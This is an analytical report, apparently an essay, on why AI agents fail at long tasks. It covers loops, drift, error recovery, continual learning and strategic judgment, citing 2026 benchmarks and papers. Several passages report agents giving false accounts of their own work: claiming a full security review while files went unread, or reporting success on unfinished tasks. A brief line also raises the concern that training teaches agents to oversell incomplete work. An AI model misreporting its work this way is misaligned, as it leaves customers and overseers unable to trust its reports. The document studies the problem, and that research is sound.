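In that example the agent got stuck. It tried to fix the problem, but nothing it could still do would work. Looping is cruder, because the agent repeats what has already failed. *TIDE* (2026) distinguishes loops from harmless detours. An agent completes a cycle when it returns to exactly the same state without progress, and it loops only if it immediately repeats that cycle. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent on the repeats. If an agent goes through the same three-action cycle five times in a row during a 100-action run, the last four count as repeats, so the ratio is 12 per cent.

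Capable models often escape from loops when the task is easy. In the *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can find a route between Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13 per cent of the easy tasks and recovered in 62 per cent of those. On the medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73 per cent of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29 per cent of those cases and Llama in 17 per cent. On the hardest tasks, several models returned to the same page six or more times. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that common agent frameworks let programmers cap the number of steps. A cap limits how long a loop can run but doesn't complete the task.

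An agent that drifts keeps working competently towards the wrong goal. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent told to buy only new goods. It set the right filter at the start, but after many pages it put a refurbished item in the cart, even though the instruction was still in its context.

False completion is when an agent reports success on unfinished work. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), most failed runs ran out of time, but agents ended 124 runs themselves, some with most of the work done and plenty of time left. Agents that control a body can be much further from finishing when they report success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), 65 to 88 per cent of their false reports came before they had made any progress.

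The best evidence on whether recent models falsely report work as complete comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). It tested 12 models on jobs such as a security audit of a billing service, with files short enough to all fit in the model's context together. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. The agents left at least one file uncovered in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, they either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

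Requiring the agents to divide the work among helper agents raised coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. This is a problem for any population of agents that rely on reports from their own copies. It would also be a problem for an agent with paying customers, who might not discover the missing work for months.

### Where the trouble starts

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were command-line work, 565 software repair and 102 biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the command-line and software repair runs into 88 predefined types, 78 of which occurred. A second model often chose a different type for the same mistake, so the results for the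 ten broad families of mistakes are more reliable than those for single types.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45 per cent of all mistakes. Only about a third of these were new errors, and the rest followed from an earlier problem. Errors of reasoning and planning caused 46 per cent of first mistakes. After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent they never acknowledged the mistake. Without an error message or other visible sign, they caught it in only about one run in seven. In about 43 per cent of the failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake.

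After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time in software repair and 5.3 per cent of the time in command-line work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4 and 58.1 per cent. If only the previous step mattered, the average burst of wrong steps would last

1 / (1 − 0.404) ≈ 1.7 steps in software repair, and

1 / (1 − 0.581) ≈ 2.4 steps in command-line work.

So agents soon go back to taking sensible steps, but those steps often build on a mistake they haven't fixed. In about 84 per cent of the failed runs, the last step looked correct. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next more likely, which Ord's constant rate of failure does not account for. Some of the effect may instead arise because an agent makes many wrong steps on a task that is beyond it, whether or not one leads to another. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on METR's tasks suggest that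 such tasks are common.

In software repair, agents overlooked 76 per cent of their first mistakes but still solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks. In command-line work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error that the agent has missed and a passing test confirms the repair. They saw the same general pattern of failure under four scaffolds and concluded that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold.

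The study did not vary the feedback on any given task, though, so the two fields may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. The paper calls its findings on recovery "directional". The software and command-line runs also used older models, all from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2). Newer models, up to GPT-5.5, appear only in the 102 biology runs.

### Planning, forgetting and bigger models

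Wang and colleagues asked how failures change as a task gets longer. Their project, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't count. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. For web and operating-system work, they chose tasks that GPT-5-mini could complete, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They used a similar approach for databases and simulated robot arms, and collected more than 3,100 runs.

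As tasks got longer, success held up for a while and then collapsed, very early in web tasks and later in operating-system and database work. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with human labels on the 40 runs that people also labelled. Planning errors and forgetting became the main causes of failure on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" for cases like the refurbished item, where the instruction is still in the context but the agent stops acting on it. The model's weights have not changed, so this differs from the catastrophic forgetting that happens during training.

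Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix these failures. Their evidence doesn't really test this, because the published curves come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which were released within months of each other in 2025. Two models that close together can't show what several further generations would do, and METR's longest time horizon has grown more than fourfold since then. The remedies they recommend, such as checking plans during a run and reminding the agent of old instructions, are mostly improvements to the scaffold. If these worked, forgetting would be an engineering gap, even though larger models had not closed it.

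### Ways to rescue a run

Zhuang and colleagues built a scaffold that saves the agent's context and files together at every step. An agent that judges itself stuck can restore both from an earlier checkpoint of its choice and carry back a note on what went wrong. In the astronomy task, an agent using the scaffold made the same mistake with the catalogue program, then went back to the moment before it. This restored the six damaged files and kept the repaired library, and the agent met all ten requirements. Another agent started from scratch after each failure, with notes on its past attempts. It never met all ten requirements in 26 attempts, because each restart also discarded the finished repairs.

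Zhuang and colleagues tested these methods on 82 engineering assignments of their own and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard set of command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues instead trained a small verifier, Scout, to judge an agent's finished attempts and pick the best one. They tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

| Remedy | Tasks | Success without it | Success with it |
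|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint | 82 assignments | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| Restart with notes | 82 assignments | 62.2% | 78.0% |
| Block actions that a monitor thinks unsafe | 82 assignments | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| Return to a checkpoint | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| Restart with notes | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Pick the best of several attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
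| Pick the best of several attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |

The checkpoint results in the table are for GPT-5.4, a model from earlier in 2026 that OpenAI has since replaced. The largest gain came on tasks that Zhuang and colleagues designed around operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, where returning to a checkpoint should help most. On Terminal-Bench, agents with checkpoints completed four more of the 89 tasks. A fairer test of recovery started from 50 runs that had already failed. Agents that continued from the failed state rescued four, while agents that could return to a checkpoint rescued 15.

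A checkpoint needs to restore both the agent's context and its files. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the context, success fell to 43.9 per cent, worse than with no checkpoints at all, because the agent's memory no longer matched the files. Restoring the files alone gave 65.9 per cent, only slightly better than carrying on without restoring anything.

These results also qualify the finding that the scaffold makes no difference to recovery. Rahman and colleagues compared existing scaffolds, whereas Zhuang and colleagues added a new function to three scaffolds and improved success with each by 16 to 26 percentage points. But the agent still needed an outside checker to detect its failures. After each submission, the checker reported the first unmet requirement, and Zhuang and colleagues say that their method relies on this check to identify stalled runs. The method also restores only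 files, so an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong person cannot get it back by reloading a checkpoint.

An independent verifier avoids the first of these problems if it can judge work without knowing the right answer. General-purpose models are bad at this. The best of six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact first mistake in 27 per cent of failed software runs and 32 per cent of failed command-line runs. Scout did better with far fewer parameters because it was trained on runs in which people had labelled the mistakes. But Scout can choose among attempts only if the agent has completed several at the same job, which is possible when writing code but usually not when negotiating with a supplier.

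Training the agents themselves to recover from mistakes is the remedy with the least evidence. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier like Scout could reward an agent for each correct step instead of only for the final result, but they haven't trained an agent this way. Smyth and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's concern that training is also teaching agents to aim for apparent success and oversell incomplete work.

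### Does an agent only need to be told?

People who see the missing skills as engineering gaps can point to software repair, where tests expose mistakes and agents mostly recover. If feedback is what matters, companies could supply more of it in other kinds of work, with automatic checks, clearer error messages and records that an agent can compare with its own account of what it did. A sceptic will answer that somebody has to build those checks in advance. In an unfamiliar setting nobody has, so an agent that catches one mistake in seven unprompted would still miss the rest.

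*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this more directly by having 12 models take over just after the same 129 errors. Agents had made these errors by themselves in customer service, in sequences of scripted requests and in personal apps. Many were silent. For example, an agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line received a message that it had succeeded. Some of the agents taking over got no help, some were told only that an error had occurred, some were also told where it was, and some received guidance on how to repair it.

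The best model fully recovered from 16 per cent of the errors without help and 27 per cent with repair guidance. In the scripted requests, telling agents that they had made a mistake, or even which action it was, made almost no difference. Guidance on the repair raised corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs on errors known to be fixable, but only 37 of the 70 were complete recoveries. Several agents corrected an error and later undid the correction. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the usual test of success left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

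Rahman and colleagues found something similar in their own runs. In software repair, agents solved 76 per cent of tasks after a first mistake whether or not they had noticed it. In command-line work, they solved 18 per cent when they had noticed and 16 per cent when they had not. So detection is probably only part of the difficulty. A software test often shows what is wrong and lets the agent try a repair and see whether it worked, while a bare warning that an earlier step was wrong does neither. Improving agents' environments is therefore harder than it first appears, because useful feedback has to contain some of the knowledge needed for the repair.

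The low recovery rates need careful interpretation. Dokme and colleagues included 15 errors, out of 129, that were provably impossible to correct, and another 57 for which they could not establish whether a fix existed. Most agents were also taking over from a different model, and in customer service an agent failed if it repaired the damage without telling the user. With repair guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 13 of the 18 customer-service errors that had a known fix.

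Agents recover more easily from everyday slips. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 55 per cent of their errors in desktop tasks and 33 per cent in web tasks. When an agent visibly recognised a desktop error, it recovered within two more steps 73 per cent of the time. These rates are much higher than those in the other studies, probably because they include many small errors that set the agent back only a step or two. Agents seem able to correct a wrong click, but much less able to repair a wrong assumption that has already changed the state of their work.

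### Progress between generations

There are signs of improvement. One of METR's 2023 agents often got stuck in loops, whereas Gemini 3 Pro escapes most of its loops when the route is easy. In *ParaRecover* (2026), larger models recovered much better than smaller ones, although replanning after an error was their weakest skill and errors that spanned several turns were harder for all of them. Of the 18 fixable customer-service errors, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 13, while Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, corrected ten but fully recovered from none.

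Honest reporting shows much less of a trend. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47 per cent of the reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study, the highest rate of any model, while the small open model Qwen3.8-27B did so in 43 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed that it had left files unread in only three of the 59 runs where this happened, compared with 25 of 61 for Claude Opus 5. The large differences between companies suggest that training choices matter here at least as much as ability.

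These results don't establish a trend, because the tests, tasks and definitions of recovery all differ. Dokme and colleagues have published their saved situations, so evaluators could give the same errors to each new generation of agents, but they would also need fresh errors each time because developers can train on the published ones. The result to look for is how often agents recover unaided from silent errors that have a known fix. If that rate rose with each generation about as steadily as time horizons have, it would be hard to argue that agents lack some basic ability to repair their own work. If it stayed low through several generations and recovery improved only with repair guidance, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

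The same comparison should include software repair with the tests and error messages hidden. Agents already recover well when they have those signals. If a newer model recovered nearly as well without them, that would show it had learned to check its own work.

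## Whether agents can learn on the job

An agent that fixes a mistake can repeat it days later if it keeps nothing from the fix. An agent that had to live on its earnings for months could not afford to do that often. It would need continual learning, which Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, defines strictly in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026) as "sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons". By this definition, an agent should learn from a few examples as they arrive and still know the lesson much later.

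### Three places to keep experience

An agent can keep experience in its context, in notes outside the model, or in the model's weights.

Anything in the context influences what the model writes next, so an agent can adapt without any training. Patel noticed this when he wrote essays with a language model. Its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. By the end of a session it had picked up some of his taste, but it lost this when the next session began.

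Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that several companies' models can hold one to two million tokens (words and word fragments) in context, and that two million tokens is about 25 novels. An agent that read and wrote 100,000 tokens a day would fill a two-million-token context in 20 days and would need about 18 million tokens for six months of work. Models can also perform worse well before the context is full. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that this may happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use long ones.

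An agent's notes can grow far beyond its context window because the scaffold loads only the passages that look relevant to a new job. This goes wrong when the agent writes down the wrong thing, the scaffold fetches the wrong passage, or a note is out of date. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* gives the example of Claude's memory system, which often ends an answer with something irrelevant, such as how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search.

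A model doesn't need to look up a lesson stored in its weights. The lesson would affect everything the model does, so it can also affect behavior it shouldn't.

### Why new learning destroys old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of old skills through new training. It happens because many skills depend on the same weights in a network, so a change that helps one can damage another. According to Transformer, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

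A little calculus shows when this happens. Let L_old be the model's error on its old tasks, L_new its error on the new ones, and η the size of a training step. Training on the new tasks moves the weights in the direction that reduces L_new fastest. For a small step, the old error changes by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where each ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which that error rises fastest. If the two gradients point broadly the same way, learning the new tasks also improves the old ones. If they point in opposite directions, each step makes the old tasks worse. Nothing then pulls the weights back, because training is no longer measuring the old error.

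The simplest remedy is to mix old material in with the new, so that training also counts errors on the old material. That works, but the company has to keep the old material and pay to train on it repeatedly. Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares these to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

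Updating the weights while an agent works is even harder, because somebody has to turn a day's work into training examples and decide which outcomes were good. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it was solving, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. People currently do the first two of these tasks.

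A single agent also gets very little data from its own work. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as a person. A company can make up for that with an enormous number of practice attempts, but a working agent might see only a few hundred customers a year.

A model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people trying to corrupt it, and would need new safety checks after every update.

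### The prediction for 2026

In a June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Sutskever agreed on Patel's podcast several months later. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Some people thought the debate over continual learning mattered less than it seemed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that continued scaling, without a new method, would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi wrote that language models could have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually.

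By early December 2026 Douglas's prediction looked wrong, at least if a satisfying solution means a model that keeps learning as people use it. Pathways AI, writing after the July attack on Hugging Face, described continual learning as the work of scaffolds and text files, and treated nightly updates to the weights as part of an "endgame vision". In September, Business Standard's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* reported that researchers at Google and Microsoft were turning records of agents' past work into reusable procedures, without necessarily changing the underlying model. Google's Dream-RSI, for example, turns records of earlier attempts at a problem into a simulator, where an agent can test a new search strategy without repeating those attempts. Google said this cut agent calls by a factor of up to 162 compared with one existing system. In October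 the *Continual Learning Exam* ran every agent with frozen weights and found that continual learning remained a key challenge for their scaffolds.

A company may have a better method that it has not released. Douglas might also count notes that are good enough as a satisfying solution, which would make his prediction harder to judge. Amodei's claim was weaker, and a missed date doesn't refute it.

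### How much agents gain from experience

Scaffolds could still let agents with frozen weights learn well enough on the job, and this can be measured. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of related problems in six fields: software repair, radio monitoring, disease studies, database questions, sales forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden regularity that an agent can discover only by working through the problems.

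In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. Table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of that allowance it leaves unused. Once it knows how the data is organised, it should need far fewer queries. Halfway through, tables get new names and columns get new formats, so some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

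Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh on every problem. This separates learning from ability, since a strong model scores well either way. The measure is

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r_with and r_without are the average scores with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible average. If a system averaged 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum was 1, its gain would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent.

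| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Whole history in the context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
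| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Notepad that the model updates | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Whole history in the context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Some of the rest may be out of reach, because even a perfect learner starts each sequence knowing nothing. There is no human score to compare with yet, but Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *Continual Learning Bench*, says work on one is under way.

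Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems, but their table is less clear-cut. Mem0 matched the full context when both used GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned slightly more with a notepad. The uncertainty is also wide, at plus or minus nine points for GPT-5.4 with its full history. The test favors keeping everything in context because its sequences are fairly short. In his talk, Asawa accepted that the sequences were of medium length and had not pushed this method to its limits.

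Gains varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. The top system gained clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the database work, its experience mostly helped it avoid scoring zero. It gained almost nothing in software repair, poker and the disease studies.

Asawa describes two failures to learn. In the sales task, a model was told that its forecast was too high, so it cut the forecast and then learned that the new one was too low. A person would have tried something in between, but the model went back to its first forecast. In the disease task, a system with a notepad wrongly dismissed definitions from an earlier study as irrelevant.

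Asawa and colleagues also used the benchmark to test how well agents handled the first problem after each change of conditions, before they had any new feedback. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, had carried over almost nothing useful. They learned mainly by meeting the same conditions repeatedly. This is a poor sign for an agent that must keep working as its customers and services change.

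None of these models is among the newest. On 25 November, Snorkel AI still listed the same 12 systems as the paper. Two other studies used newer models. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on sequences of machine-learning research tasks. Agents that kept what they had built up from earlier tasks produced valid solutions sooner, but their final results were not consistently better.

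The other study, Continual-ARC, gives agents a stream of small puzzles that later return with new inputs. Agents have 16 points per puzzle. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses one point, and failing to solve the puzzle uses all 16. According to the blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), three agent scaffolds running GPT-6 Luna saved almost no points with their built-in memories. One of them, hermes-agent, retrieved its stored skills nearly every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. When told to store one working program per puzzle, the same scaffolds saved between 17 and 62 per cent of the points that learning could save.

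This is some of the best evidence that part of the problem is an engineering gap. The weights and scaffolds were the same, and a single instruction about what to keep made most of the difference. But a person had to know that a program was the right thing to keep. That is easy to know for puzzles that return in the same form and much harder for a business, where nobody knows in advance which details of today's job will matter later.

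### Working without a reset

METR's time horizon doesn't measure performance on sequences of jobs, where each job starts from the state the last one left. *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues that is under review for a 2027 conference, studies such sequences. It adapts two existing tests, Gaia2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for software work, so that conversation history, memory, files and the effects of earlier actions carry over between tasks.

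Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that agents which did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as old context, files and errors built up. Froger and colleagues then tried sequential reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for one task at a time, so leaving a messy folder or a misleading note at the end does not lower its reward. Training on a sequence of tasks lets an agent learn how its earlier actions limit its later ones. Agents trained this way became more reliable, including on kinds of task they had not practised.

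Voss gives no scores, so the sizes of the two effects are unclear, and other researchers have not yet confirmed either one. If the transfer holds up, it weakens Patel's argument that every workplace would need its own training, because companies could teach the general habit of keeping good records. The agent's weights still would not change on the job, because the training happens beforehand and the agent then works with what fits in its context and notes.

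Starting afresh can also hurt. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, reset the agents' environment partway through. This helped agents whose work so far was poor and hurt those whose work was good. Agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. They relied on what they had already built and checked less, which may leave early mistakes in place. An agent would therefore need to recognize when its own records were doing more harm than good, and agents are bad at this kind of self-checking.

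### Methods that change the weights

Several research groups have tried to let a model learn while it works. In test-time training, the model treats the text it is reading as training material. After each passage xₜ, it makes a small update to some of its weights W:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

where ℓ is an error the model can calculate without a teacher, such as how badly it predicted the passage. The updated weights then act as a compressed memory of what it has read.

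Titans, which Google published in December 2024, adds a small memory module to a frozen main model and updates the module when something surprising happens. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, arranges the weights in layers that change at different speeds, so that fast weights can take in new information at once while slow ones preserve old skills. Nested Learning was inspired by the brain, where fast and slow waves help coordinate different groups of neurons.

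HOPE, a model that Google built with Nested Learning, beat standard models on several benchmarks. But it has only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, while Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that HOPE forgot less, but did not test whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Liu said the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that it was enough on its own. Karpathy was more hopeful and thought the field might be three to five big papers away from a solution.

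Asawa and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly judged test-time training by how well a model predicts text, takes in new facts or performs on a new task after training for it. These measures don't show whether an agent improves over a sequence of real jobs. Their own benchmark measures this, but they have not yet run any weight-based method on it, so their results don't show whether such methods would beat notes or a long context at this kind of learning.

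There are two very different ideas of how to reach a working method. Asawa thinks researchers are wrong to add learning to models whose training never prepared them for it, and would design the whole training process around learning from the start. The *AI 2027* writer who replied to Patel expects companies to take a clumsier route, running extra training on recent data, including on-the-job work, every week and later every day, until automated research finds something more elegant. Greenblatt, in another reply, thought a little extra training, perhaps run by the AI itself, would probably have solved the podcasting tasks that frustrated Patel. No company had offered this as an easy-to-use feature.

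### What an agent that lasts for months would need

The best argument for learning in the weights, which Patel makes on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that a context cannot keep growing as an agent learns from more and more users. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this is part of why they can apply it to new cases. A model stores text in its context more like the few people who remember random tables of numbers years later. Some skills are also hard to write down, such as playing the saxophone, Patel's example. Practice in simulators cannot easily replace experience on the job. Nobody can run a thousand copies of the same business to see which decision made it succeed, so an agent would have to learn a lot from very few examples.

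Patel also gives the best argument against his own view. A model is trained once and then used in billions of sessions, so inefficient training matters little if the model learns quickly within a session, and that ability has been improving. New employees often need six months to become useful, but a model might one day hold six months of experience in its context. The work that agents do best, such as programming, already produces records in text. An agent selling small programming jobs would mostly have to remember prices, promises to customers, and which fixes failed, all of which it could write down.

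Switching to a newer, better model would improve an agent's general skills, and the agent could carry over its notes without any retraining. But the new model would have no information about the agent's customers beyond what the notes contained, and notes written to suit the old model's habits might even mislead the new one.

A self-sustaining agent seems less likely to need weight updates if it sticks to a narrow line of work with quick feedback than if it has to enter an unfamiliar trade, where its notes are of little use and the model's training may not help. Even in narrow work, benchmark results suggest that today's agents miss much of what they could learn.

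Tests of finished work do not show whether agents can learn on the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. A model could fail that test because it learns badly or because it lacked the necessary skills from the start. A better test would run each new generation of models through the same long sequence of jobs three times, once with a full context, once with notes and once with weight updates. If the gain from notes and contexts rose steadily across generations, the ability Patel says is missing would begin to look like an engineering gap. There is little sign of that so far. Claude Opus 4.7 came out two months after Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost more to run, but it gained less from experience.

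An agent on its own would also have trouble learning by changing its weights. If it rents a model from an AI company, only the company can change the weights, although some companies sell customers limited extra training. To train itself freely, the agent would need its own copy of a model, either stolen or from a developer that publishes its weights, and enough computing power for both training and its paid work.

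## Judgment when feedback is slow or the obstacle is new

Notes and weight updates help an agent only if it can tell which of its choices were worth repeating. A programmer can tell by running the tests, but the caterer who lost her marquee firm may never know whether she chose the right replacement. A self-supporting agent would face many choices like hers, such as which service to sell and when to give up on it. METR found agents weak at strategic judgment, based partly on eight open-ended challenges. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes these as ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. People mostly agree that the weakness exists, but they disagree about whether it will shrink as models get better at everything else.

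### Why checkable work improves fastest

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt a, and training then changes its weights by

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a)

where η is the size of the step, π(a) is the probability that the model makes that attempt, and R is the verdict, +1 for good and −1 for bad. The gradient points in the direction that makes the attempt more likely, so a bad verdict makes it less likely.

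For a computer program, the company can get R in seconds by running tests, and the verdict is nearly always right. Now suppose that R comes from a judge who is right with probability q. Each wrong verdict pushes the weights the wrong way, so on average the useful push shrinks to 2q − 1 of its full size. With a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time, only a fifth of it remains. The random variation between attempts does not shrink, so training needs roughly

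1 / (2q − 1)² = 1 / 0.2² = 25

times as many attempts to get the same result. This assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge reliably prefers confident prose to sound reasoning, extra attempts only teach the model to write confident prose.

Slow feedback makes judgment harder to train. A business decision that takes three months to play out allows only four rounds of practice a year, and the result doesn't show which of the agent's many choices in that time mattered. Nobody can write a practice exercise for an unforeseen obstacle, so companies can only train agents on many different obstacles and hope that the skill carries over.

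Recent progress fits this account. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes striking gains from reinforcement learning where answers are easy to verify. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 per cent during 2025, largely without bigger training runs. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a test where models work without external tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their training on working without tools, though it has only about a year of data from before the new training methods. If that is right, progress depends on which skills companies choose to train as well as on which results they can check.

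*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post based on reading many agent transcripts, offers two guesses at why models do so much better on some software tasks than on others. Models may do better when a task closely resembles the training data, and when an agent can improve its answer in small steps, keeping each change that raises the score. The post suggests that tasks of the second kind are common in training but also inherently easier for models. If so, giving companies a way to train models' judgment would narrow the gap without closing it.

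Benchmarks favour the same kind of work, because evaluators also need to score thousands of attempts cheaply. One caveat that Witkin quotes from METR is a reduced "need for sensible value judgments". Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks.

### METR's two tests of judgment

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to correct this bias by adding tasks whose answers a program cannot check. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations as their job, scored the designs. A good design has to measure something important and be hard to cheat on, and a designer often can't be sure of either until people have tried it.

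According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Secondary accounts conflict, however, and in a milder version, the newest models produced a few designs of borderline usefulness. The models did much worse than METR's own researchers in both versions, but newer models appear better than older ones only in the milder version.

In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had tested Claude Opus 5.5 on similar material, a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. If the November test worked the same way, it used human ratings in place of a correct answer, and a model that disagreed with the raters for good reasons would have lost marks. Newsroom America gives no scores for either test, so the size of the gap is unclear.

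The two tests measure different things, since an agent may recognise a good plan without being able to produce one. If models could judge plans well, an agent could propose twenty and keep the best. The philosophy result suggests that models can't yet judge as well as people.

METR warns that trends in this area are hard to establish. A test on which every design fails gives the same result for a hopeless model and for one that is nearly good enough. Suppose METR's staff rated 20 designs from one model and found none of them useful. A model whose designs were useful 14 per cent of the time would still produce 20 failures in a row about once in 20 tries, since

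(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Rating many more designs would help, but experts have to read each one, and their standards may change as they see more of them.

According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work. He had helped lead a detailed study with a similar result a few months earlier, so his lack of surprise is not independent evidence.

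### Six days on an unpublished question

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online or have learned them in training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables of data, no longer resembles the data it is meant to handle.

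Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, paid access to specialised chips, its own computer and the open web. It could also request reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from another AI agent that saw only the finished paper. The original authors then graded the papers as they would for a conference.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
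| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a fault in the scaffold and a deadline extension. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions beforehand. Of the eleven who predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, nine expected that they would. The group's median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

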